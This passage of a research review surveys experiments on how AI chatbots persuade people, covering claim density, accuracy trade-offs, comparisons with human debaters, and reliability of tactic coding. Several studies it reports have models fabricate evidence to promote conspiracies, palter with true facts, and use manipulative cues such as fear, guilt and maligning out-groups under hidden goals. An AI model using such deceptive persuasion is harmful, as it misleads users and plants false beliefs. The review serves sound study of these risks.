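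The assistant's identity seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues randomly told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or a human expert, and also varied whether the model sounded human. Neither change made a significant difference. A later experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concludes in its full title that chatbots work "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

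The version without counterevidence is the most informative because it is the only one that failed to change people's minds. This shows that the evidence was needed, but not that people weighed it as evidence. Removing the evidence also removes the numbers, names and dates, and much of what makes the writer look well informed. None of the eight versions replaced the evidence with equally impressive but irrelevant facts, which would have tested whether looking well informed was enough.

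Other findings in *Just the Facts* support the view that people were reasoning. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) changed their minds more. Those who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. An analysis of the tactics in the transcripts also supported their explanation.

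### Eight ways of trying to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to:

- present a lot of facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- appeal to what other people think;
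- connect the issue to the listener's moral values;
- draw the listener out before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing;
- use techniques from parliamentary debates;
- choose freely among all of these.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and the prompts for moral values and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

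GPT-4o also moved opinion 2.9 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word message, an increase of 41%, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points further. A static message can't answer the reader's objections, but it is also shorter than a conversation and contains fewer claims, so this comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average. In the simplest version, the model received the person's starting rating and their written explanation of it. Users can state their reasons during any conversation, which may explain why the added effect was small even though the AI in the debunking studies answered each person's own reasons. If Dana says that the charge looks like a tax on commuters, the assistant can answer her objection without being given information about her beforehand.

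### More claims, and a smaller share of them true

To find out what the successful conversations had in common, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all. The number of such claims in a conversation is its claim density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

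Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) because it compares only eight prompts, though across several sets of conversations. Across all the models, prompts and training methods tested, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that these conditions produced.

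The experiment randomized the prompts but not the model's claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone, length and choice of arguments, any of which could have helped persuade people. The experiment therefore shows that asking for facts makes a model more persuasive, but gives weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason.

Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate (scoring above 50). But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Each conversation therefore contained about 15 accurate claims instead of 8, and about 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

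A training method produced a smaller version of this trade-off. For each reply, the open models generated at least 12 candidates, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

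The false claims may have added nothing to the models' persuasiveness. In one arm, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while its persuasiveness fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The increase in inaccurate claims was too small for this result to be conclusive, but other results are consistent with it. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations also made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate without a detectable change in persuasion.

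The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers co-led the study, offers one explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* A model trying to fill a conversation with facts may run out of reliable ones and add weaker material. Asking for more claims would then increase both persuasion and error, but the errors would not cause the persuasion.

### Holding the AI to human speed

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, and the models tried to persuade people by providing information. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

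| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

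The researchers then tested a slower version of the AI. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The slower version took about as long as the debaters and averaged 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). In the same experiment, the unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slower version.

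Under the constraint, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, removing 25 claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that each extra claim adds less as the number of claims grows. The 2026 analysis accordingly related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims.

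Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7. A loss of warmth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Sounding more certain does not explain the AI's lead over the human persuaders. The AI used fewer intensifying words than they did but also hedged less, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead.

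But the constraint changed several things at once. Short replies leave less room for explanation as well as for facts, and slow replies give the listener time to think of objections. In an analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This is only a correlation, and the experiment didn't include an AI that wrote long replies with few claims.

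The result also seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where short replies still worked, but the two can be reconciled. The constrained AI still persuaded people about as well as a coached champion, losing only its advantage. A conspiracy theory may also depend on one or two supposed facts that a brief, well-aimed reply can refute, whereas a view on a policy usually draws on many considerations.

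### The same AI arguing for and against a conspiracy

If people respond to good evidence, an AI should be less persuasive when it argues for a false claim than when it argues against it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence.

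One participant was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o backed the theory with made-up evidence, and the rating rose to 99. After the experiment, the researchers told participants like this one that the AI might have deceived them, and had a second AI correct the false claims. This participant's rating then fell to 10.

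The averages were less extreme but still large. In the table, a "false" claim is one that an automated checker scored below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | Share of claims false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
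| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were allowed to lie, they were not consistently more persuasive arguing for the truth, even though the checker rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy higher on the strength of its arguments and on telling them something new. The researchers point out that this AI had an easier job socially, since it was confirming a theory the participant already found partly credible.

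When the researchers instructed the AI to be accurate, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o failed to promote the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the advantage for debunking shrank from 6.4 points to 3.1, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

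The comparison between GPT-4o with and without the instruction also has a weakness. The researchers ran these as separate experiments instead of assigning the instruction at random, and the participants differed. Their average age was 59 without the instruction and 48 with it. Within the accuracy experiment, however, the researchers randomly assigned which side each participant heard, so the finding that debunking worked better there is more reliable.

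GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it had already received the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote conspiracies, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

Accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points, and the version restricted to accurate arguments raised it by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by stressing a suspicious detail and leaving out its innocent explanation.

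### How reliable is automated fact-checking?

All these findings about accuracy depend on software that judges claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested theirs in 2025 by having two professional fact-checkers assess 198 of the AI's messages. The software's claim counts correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.87, and its accuracy scores at 0.84.

These are good results for a task that no team could do by hand on this scale. Several things make them less reassuring than they look:

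- A correlation shows that the software and the professionals ranked messages similarly, but not that their scores were equally high. A checker that marked every claim 15 points too low could still have a perfect correlation, yet it would get the share of accurate claims wrong.
- The researchers chose the 198 messages to cover the whole range from inaccurate to accurate. In ordinary conversations, where most claims are accurate, the correlation would probably be lower.
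- All the messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Other models may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

The date of the check matters too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same kind of system and warns that its accuracy figures might differ from those from 2025 partly because online information had changed.

Costello and colleagues used a different system, in which a small OpenAI model extracted the claims and Perplexity's Sonar Pro checked them against the web. They rely on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that Sonar Pro agrees with professional fact-checkers. That study of conversations about elections in three countries found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates. A checker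 could produce this difference if its web sources favoured one side, but not if its errors affected both sides equally.

The number of claims in a conversation depends on what counts as a claim. In the first three conspiracy experiments, the AI made about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory. An auditor comparing claim density between studies would first need to know which kind of claim each team counted.

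Comparisons within a study are safer than the absolute figures, because the same checker rated both sides. If the checker rates all claims too harshly, both of GPT-4o's accuracy figures are too low, but the fall from 78% to 62% could still be real. Even a perfect checker would miss paltering, which is misleading people with claims that are individually true.

### Evidence, or what looks like evidence?

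The AI in these experiments may be persuasive because people respond to evidence and it can supply a lot of it. But people may instead be responding to anything that looks like evidence, because they can't check it during a conversation.

The AI failed to change people's minds when it used no counterevidence, but succeeded when participants knew it wanted to change their minds. Both results favour the view that evidence persuades people, and neither flattery nor trust in a neutral machine would explain both well. The conspiracy experiments also show some signs that people were sensitive to truth. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

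In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the conspiracy by 24 percentage points. Promoting the conspiracy raised that proportion by at most 9 points, even with models that changed private belief as much as debunking did. Participants may have had doubts about the AI's case that their ratings did not show. They may also have been protecting their reputations, in which case the difference would be a poor measure of how they judged the evidence.

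Other results suggest that people respond to appearances. Three models raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and more than 80% of the supporting claims made by two of those models were false. In the comparison with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, explaining 89% of the variation between conditions compared with 75%. This last comparison covers only 13 conditions, however, and the two counts probably rose and fell together across them.

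Some of the evidence fits both readings. Corrections more than reversed the effect of promoting a conspiracy, which may mean that people responded to better evidence. But each correction was also a conversation in which an AI made many factual claims, and it followed a notice that the first AI might have lied. The AI instructed to use only accurate arguments had a smaller effect. People may have noticed that its case was weaker, or the instruction may have left it with fewer striking things to say.

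The two readings are closer than they first appear, because people can reason well from a false premise. The experiments are consistent with this, since people seem to treat specific factual claims as reasons and mostly trust that the claims are true. Whether such people reach true or false beliefs will depend on whether the assistant is honest.

The experiments don't show whether people notice how well a claim supports the conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Only the last is rhetoric, and counting claims can't distinguish it from the others.

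### Effects outside the experiments

All these results come from people who agreed to join a study and talk with a stranger or a machine about a topic the researchers had set or asked for. In the election studies, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information. People showed some interest in them, since the 2025 participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but continued for seven on average. However, they had already set the time aside, and the AI Security Institute considers it unclear whether people would choose such conversations in daily life. Its summary also reports little evidence so far that anyone is using these systems maliciously to persuade people at scale. The effect was much smaller in the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, which is another reason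 not to assume that survey results carry over to everyday use.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be chance. A conversation just before a vote might matter more than the same conversation a year earlier.

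Some researchers have measured actions as well as ratings. In the fourth experiment against human persuaders, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or fundraisers from a firm that had worked for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, the kind that changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

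DebunkBot, a public website where anyone can argue with an AI about a conspiracy theory, is the nearest thing to a large test outside a study. In *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand reports more than 100,000 visitors and a fall in belief similar to the one in the experiments. But people who open a site called DebunkBot have chosen to hear the other side, which many conspiracy believers would not do.

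## Do the tactics found in transcripts predict how far beliefs move?

Randomised experiments can test only a few features of a conversation at a time, but a single transcript may contain dozens of tactics that the experimenters didn't assign. Researchers can label those tactics and check whether they are more common in the conversations that changed people's minds. So far, tactics have predicted belief change weakly and inconsistently, and the patterns are hard to interpret.

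### Gemini 3 Pro with and without manipulative instructions

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one that worked better and one with less risk of side effects.

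About a third of the participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told not to deceive them or invent information. For the rest, Gemini also had a hidden goal but was told to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it.

If participants were neutral or already leaned towards the goal, their view counted as strengthened when they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their final view, although the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

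| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Gemini with only a goal | Gemini told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Opponents who switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Others whose view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance | Opponents who switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Others whose view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
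| Finance | Staked a bonus on their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Opponents who switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Others whose view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had a large advantage over the cards in finance and a smaller one in policy. In health, the version of Gemini given only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The health cards may be part of the reason, since they looked like focus group reviews and changed more minds than the policy or finance cards. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

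Results differed between countries on every measure, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to act on their final view in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing views. An auditor who measured only ratings would have misjudged the effect on participants' behavior.

### Three times as many cues, similar results

In the policy conversations, the researchers' automated detector found at least one manipulative cue in 8.8% of replies when Gemini had only a goal, and in 30.3% when Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative cues. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome.

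Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that asking Gemini to be more manipulative did little to make it more persuasive on policy. It is weaker evidence that the cues themselves have no effect, since the instructions may have changed other parts of the replies. For example, a paragraph appealing to guilt leaves less room for evidence, so a persuasive cue might have replaced something equally persuasive.

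The instructions made more difference in health and finance. They raised the proportion of people who switched sides in health from 41% to 55%, and the proportion whose views strengthened in finance from 42% to 49%. But it is unclear whether the cues were responsible, because the researchers validated their cue detector only on policy conversations and did not use it elsewhere. Participants in health also rated the version with these instructions as more knowledgeable (an average of 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), so it probably differed in more than its cues.

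Within the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with what each participant did. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards Gemini's goal. Maligning an out-group was associated with more belief change, as was casting doubt on the people and institutions a user relies on for information. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these could be due to chance.

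The detector's measured accuracy depends on the test. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it was right 95% of the time. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the detector had flagged, and two non-experts labelled each reply. The new version matched those labels only 57% of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder replies, their agreement with the detector was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, and their agreement with the non-experts was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. People seem to recognise blatant manipulation but disagree about much of the rest, so an auditor should treat the 30.3% as a rough figure.

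### Different tactics after two shootings

The subject of a conversation also affects which tactics an assistant can use. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking conversations within days of two shootings, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The public knew almost nothing about why the gunman shot Trump, and somewhat more about the motives of the man accused of killing Kirk.

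The analysis covered 472 people who suspected a conspiracy after the Trump shooting and 1,042 who suspected one after Kirk's death. They either talked to a Gemini model that tried to change their minds, read a list of 15 facts about the event, or chatted with a model about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list of facts lowered it by about one point in each experiment.

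The researchers then split the model's messages into sentences, and GPT-4o labelled each sentence with any of seven strategies it used. To check the labels, they had 9 to 11 people code each of 300 sentences and took the majority view. GPT-4o's overall agreement with the majority was good (kappa = 0.62), but it varied widely between strategies.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
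| Socratic questioning | Asks questions that prompt the user to examine the belief | 0.79 |
| Building rapport | Validates feelings or stresses shared aims | 0.67 |
| Credible sources | Directs attention to how reliable a source is | 0.63 |
| Logic, facts and evidence | Rebuts the claim or offers a likelier explanation | 0.58 |
| Emphasising unknowns | Urges patience while information is incomplete | 0.57 |
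| Highlighting harms | Warns that the belief hurts people | 0.45 |
| Stories and metaphors | Makes the point through an analogy or example | 0.24 |

The figure for stories and metaphors comes from very few cases. People found them in three of the 300 sentences and GPT-4o found them in five, but they agreed on only one. They still gave the same answer for 98% of the sentences, because nearly all of them obviously contained neither. GPT-4o also overused the label for emphasising unknowns, applying it to 66 sentences when people applied it to 37.

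After the Trump shooting, the model had few facts to offer. The share of its sentences that used logic, facts and evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in earlier conversations about well-known conspiracy theories. It urged caution more often, asked more questions and put more weight on credible sources. After Kirk's death, it used a similar mix of strategies to the earlier conversations, but warned more about harms.

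Belief fell by about the same amount in both experiments, but this doesn't show that the mix of strategies is unimportant, because the experiments also used different versions of Gemini, 14 months apart, to discuss different events. Costello and colleagues suggest that brand-new conspiracy theories may be easier to shift because believers have little evidence for them either. If so, weaker arguments could have worked as well as stronger ones only because the beliefs were weaker too. The researchers recommend assigning strategies at random to find out which ones work.

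The labels also don't record whether a statement is true. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. A coder could label a sentence making this claim "logic, facts and evidence", because the definition covers pointing to facts and doesn't require them to be correct.

### Reasons and new ideas in group discussions

One study of people talking to each other did link the reasons they gave to changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed online discussions from 2021 among 617 participants at American colleges. The participants, divided into 116 groups, considered eight proposals, such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. Language models scored 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified the point and how new the idea was. The researchers compared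 each group's average scores with the change in its average opinion, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

Groups moved in the direction of what their members said. Opinion rose by a further 1.6 points for each one-point rise in average support, measured on a scale where 0 meant opposed, 1 neutral and 2 supportive. Justification, scored on a five-point scale, strengthened this link. The rise in opinion would be about 2.1 points in a group one point above average for justification and about 1.1 points in a group one point below. Novelty made no detectable difference.

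People who speak in favour of a proposal may be announcing a view they already hold, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the opinions of those who had said nothing about the proposal, on average 28% of each group. They found the same pattern, with a larger role for justification. This makes it more plausible that the statements influenced the listeners, but everyone had also read briefing materials, and the researchers had not randomly assigned some groups to hear better-justified statements.

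The model scored "justification" only by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving but unrepresentative story could therefore score well, although in the shooting study the same story might count as a separate strategy from logic and evidence. Supported opinions were associated with larger shifts, but the result doesn't show that the support was sound.

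The finding about novelty is also uncertain. The estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error included an effect nearly as large as the one for justification. When people argued with each other on ChangeMyView, those who used new vocabulary were slightly more successful.

### Ranking tactics only among people who changed their minds

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) ranks persuasion strategies using only people who reported a change of opinion, so it leaves out the people those strategies failed to persuade. The researchers had GPT-4o argue against people's views on 50 controversial topics and labelled its messages with ten strategies. Of the 166 people who talked to it, 73 reported a different opinion afterwards. Among those 73, asking the user to consider real organisations or sources ranked highest, with 83% of these messages preceding a shift in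 the user's stance, compared with 50% for logical appeals and 45% for questions about the topic.

Looking only at people who changed their minds can make a less successful tactic look better, as these invented numbers show. Suppose an assistant asks about sources in 60 conversations and uses logical appeals in another 60. In the first group, six people change their minds, five of them straight after the question. In the second, 30 people change their minds, 15 of them straight after the appeal. Among those who changed their minds, the question seems to work better, succeeding with 5 out of 6 (83%) compared with 15 out of 30 (50%) for the appeal. Among everyone, the question worked in only 5 out of 60 conversations (8%), compared with 15 out of 60 (25%) for the appeal.

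This is a selection problem because the researchers chose conversations by their outcome and left out those in which the tactics failed. Some of the 73 would probably have changed their answers anyway. People who only read an opposing statement moved an average of 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale, compared with 0.87 for those who talked to the standard chatbot, and that difference could easily be chance.

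### The assistant adapts to the user

Even a study that includes every conversation can mislead, because the assistant writes each message partly in response to the user. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o changed its stance more than the people did. It began every conversation on the opposite side from the user, but by the end it had moved an average of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, and 1.5 points when it had personal information about the user. The tactics coded in its later messages may therefore partly reflect the user's arguments.

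Suppose an assistant appeals to guilt mainly when users resist, and that doing so adds two points of belief change for every kind of user.

| Users | With an appeal to guilt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Open to persuasion | 20 users, average rise of 12 points | 80 users, average rise of 10 points |
| Resistant | 80 users, average rise of 4 points | 20 users, average rise of 2 points |
| All | 100 users, average rise of 5.6 points | 100 users, average rise of 8.4 points |

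Guilt helps in both rows, but the totals make it look harmful because most of the people who received it were hard to persuade. This is called confounding, when a third factor (here, resistance) affects both the use of the tactic and the outcome. It could explain why appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change in the Gemini 3 Pro experiments, although such appeals may also put people off. Maligning an out-group could look more persuasive than it is if Gemini did it mostly with users who had already begun to agree.

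Researchers can adjust for what they knew about users beforehand, such as their starting rating. But two people who start at 40 may respond differently to the first message, and the assistant will react to that difference. To measure the effect of an appeal to guilt, a team would have to randomly choose which users receive it, insert it at a fixed point and leave the rest of the message unchanged.

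### How coding errors hide a relationship

Coding errors usually make a real relationship look weaker. How much weaker depends on each measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. Agreement between coders is only a rough guide to reliability, but a low kappa can signal that reliability is poor.

If the errors are random, the correlation a researcher sees will be:

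observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tactic scores × reliability of the belief-change scores)

Suppose that the true correlation between a tactic and belief change is 0.4, and that the reliabilities are 0.4 for the tactic and 0.8 for belief change. Then:

0.4 × √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

The tactic really accounts for 16% of the variation in belief change (0.4 squared) but would appear to account for about 5% (0.23 squared). A study would also need about 150 conversations, rather than about 47, to have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

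A reliability of 0.8 for belief change may be too high, because the change is the difference between two ratings and contains the errors of both. If each rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The observed correlation in the example would then be about 0.18.

Coding errors can also distort how tactics rank as predictors of belief change. Suppose the true correlation with belief change is 0.4 for stories and 0.3 for questions, but coders identify stories with a reliability of 0.3 and questions with a reliability of 0.8. If belief change is measured with a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlations would be 0.20 for stories and 0.24 for questions. A ranking of tactics may therefore partly reflect how easy each one is to code.

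Researchers can divide by the same square root to estimate the true correlation, but only if the errors are random. A coder who knows that Dana moved 20 points may look harder for tactics in her transcript, which would make the correlation too high. Coders should therefore work without seeing the ratings.

### What listeners do with the message

An auditor could code every message perfectly and still not know how Dana thought about them. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments and change their attitude if the arguments hold up. On the peripheral route, they rely on simpler cues, such as whether the source is an expert. People are more likely to take the central route when they are able to think hard and have a reason to.

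In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a case for a compulsory final exam. They told some students that the exam might begin the next year and others that it would not begin for ten years. Those who might have to take it responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the expertise of the source. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo also varied the number of arguments students read, which mattered more to students with nothing at stake. Argument quality mattered more to those who might have to take the exam.

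The same message could therefore affect Dana in different ways. If she drives to work every day, she may ask whether the neighbouring city is really like hers. If she doesn't own a car and rarely visits the centre, the percentage may impress her without her thinking it through. High claim density could likewise increase persuasion by either route.

These experiments can't show whether people respond to *sound* arguments. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing which ones prompted mostly favourable thoughts, so their measure of strength is as circular as a convincingness score.

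The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe instead looked at features that argumentation theorists consider good practice whether or not they persuade. His 1998 review, which pooled earlier experiments, found that messages were more persuasive on average when they spelled out their arguments more fully and named their sources. His 1999 review found that messages that mentioned objections and answered them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that mentioned objections without answering them were less persuasive.

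This evidence suggests that good arguments are often persuasive, but that honesty can make an assistant less so. An assistant that told Dana about discounts for low-paid commuters would answer her objection and probably persuade her more. If there were no discounts, admitting that the charge would hurt those commuters might persuade her less than leaving it out, although an auditor looking for omissions should prefer the honest version.

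People may also argue back less when the other side is an AI. In *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (2025), Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more receptive to an opposing message if they believed it came from an AI, perhaps because they were less likely to suspect it of having an agenda. People who argue back less would be easier to persuade with weak reasons as well as strong ones, but receptiveness is only an indirect sign of how much they argue back. The evidence on persuasion is also mixed, since AI conversations about conspiracy theories changed beliefs about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

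Researchers can study this more directly by asking people to write down their thoughts as they read, then counting the objections. If everyone read the same message but only half of them believed an AI had written it, any difference in the counts would be due to the label. An auditor could also check whether Dana's objections concerned the weakest parts of the argument.

### Following belief from one message to the next

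*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks people to rate their belief again after every message from the AI. This shows when the belief moved, which ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't. In most of the experiments, GPT-5 sent four messages about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". Another model scored each message from 0 to 2 for logic, emotion and authority.

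The researchers sorted 84 of these traces by shape and found two patterns. In one group of 44 people, belief barely moved, with an average change equal to about 4 points out of 100. The other 40 people moved by about 44 points on average. Most of their change came early, then they drifted partway back and settled. These may not be two distinct kinds of listener, because a clustering method will divide people into groups even when they vary smoothly. But the overall average of about 23 points would describe hardly anyone in either group.

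The early movement fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that people in their transcripts became less likely to shift their stance as the conversation went on. If Dana's ratings went 40, 57, 58 and 60, the message just before the 57 would deserve the auditor's closest reading.

The trace would still not show what in that message changed the person's belief, because the message might contain a compliment, a statistic and a comparison with another city. Asking for frequent ratings may also change the conversation. Someone who has just entered a rating of 57 may want to appear consistent the next time, or may think harder about the claim than they would in an ordinary chat.

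Moore and colleagues found only weak links between rhetoric and total belief change. In 32 conversations on set topics, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, and a reanalysis of 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same tendency. Neither analysis showed a clear effect of logic or emotion. But in the analysis of the two patterns, more emotional messages were associated with the group whose beliefs moved further. Such differences are not surprising with samples this small. GPT-5 may also have adapted its tone to each person.

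### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Nobody can rerun Dana's conversation without the compliment to see what she would have done. Language models do not change their minds as people do, so they are a flawed substitute for her, even though they can read a thousand versions of the same message overnight.

In the ChangeMyView study, models playing the original poster barely beat chance at identifying persuasive replies. Chen and colleagues found that GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had not. An auditor who switched models could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether a message was persuasive.

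Averaging the models would not solve this, because they agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with people. The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Replies with inclusive words such as "we" and "our" were less successful with the models, while these words made no detectable difference to people. Models gave emotional appeals less weight than people did and were more reluctant to change their view when the original post was long.

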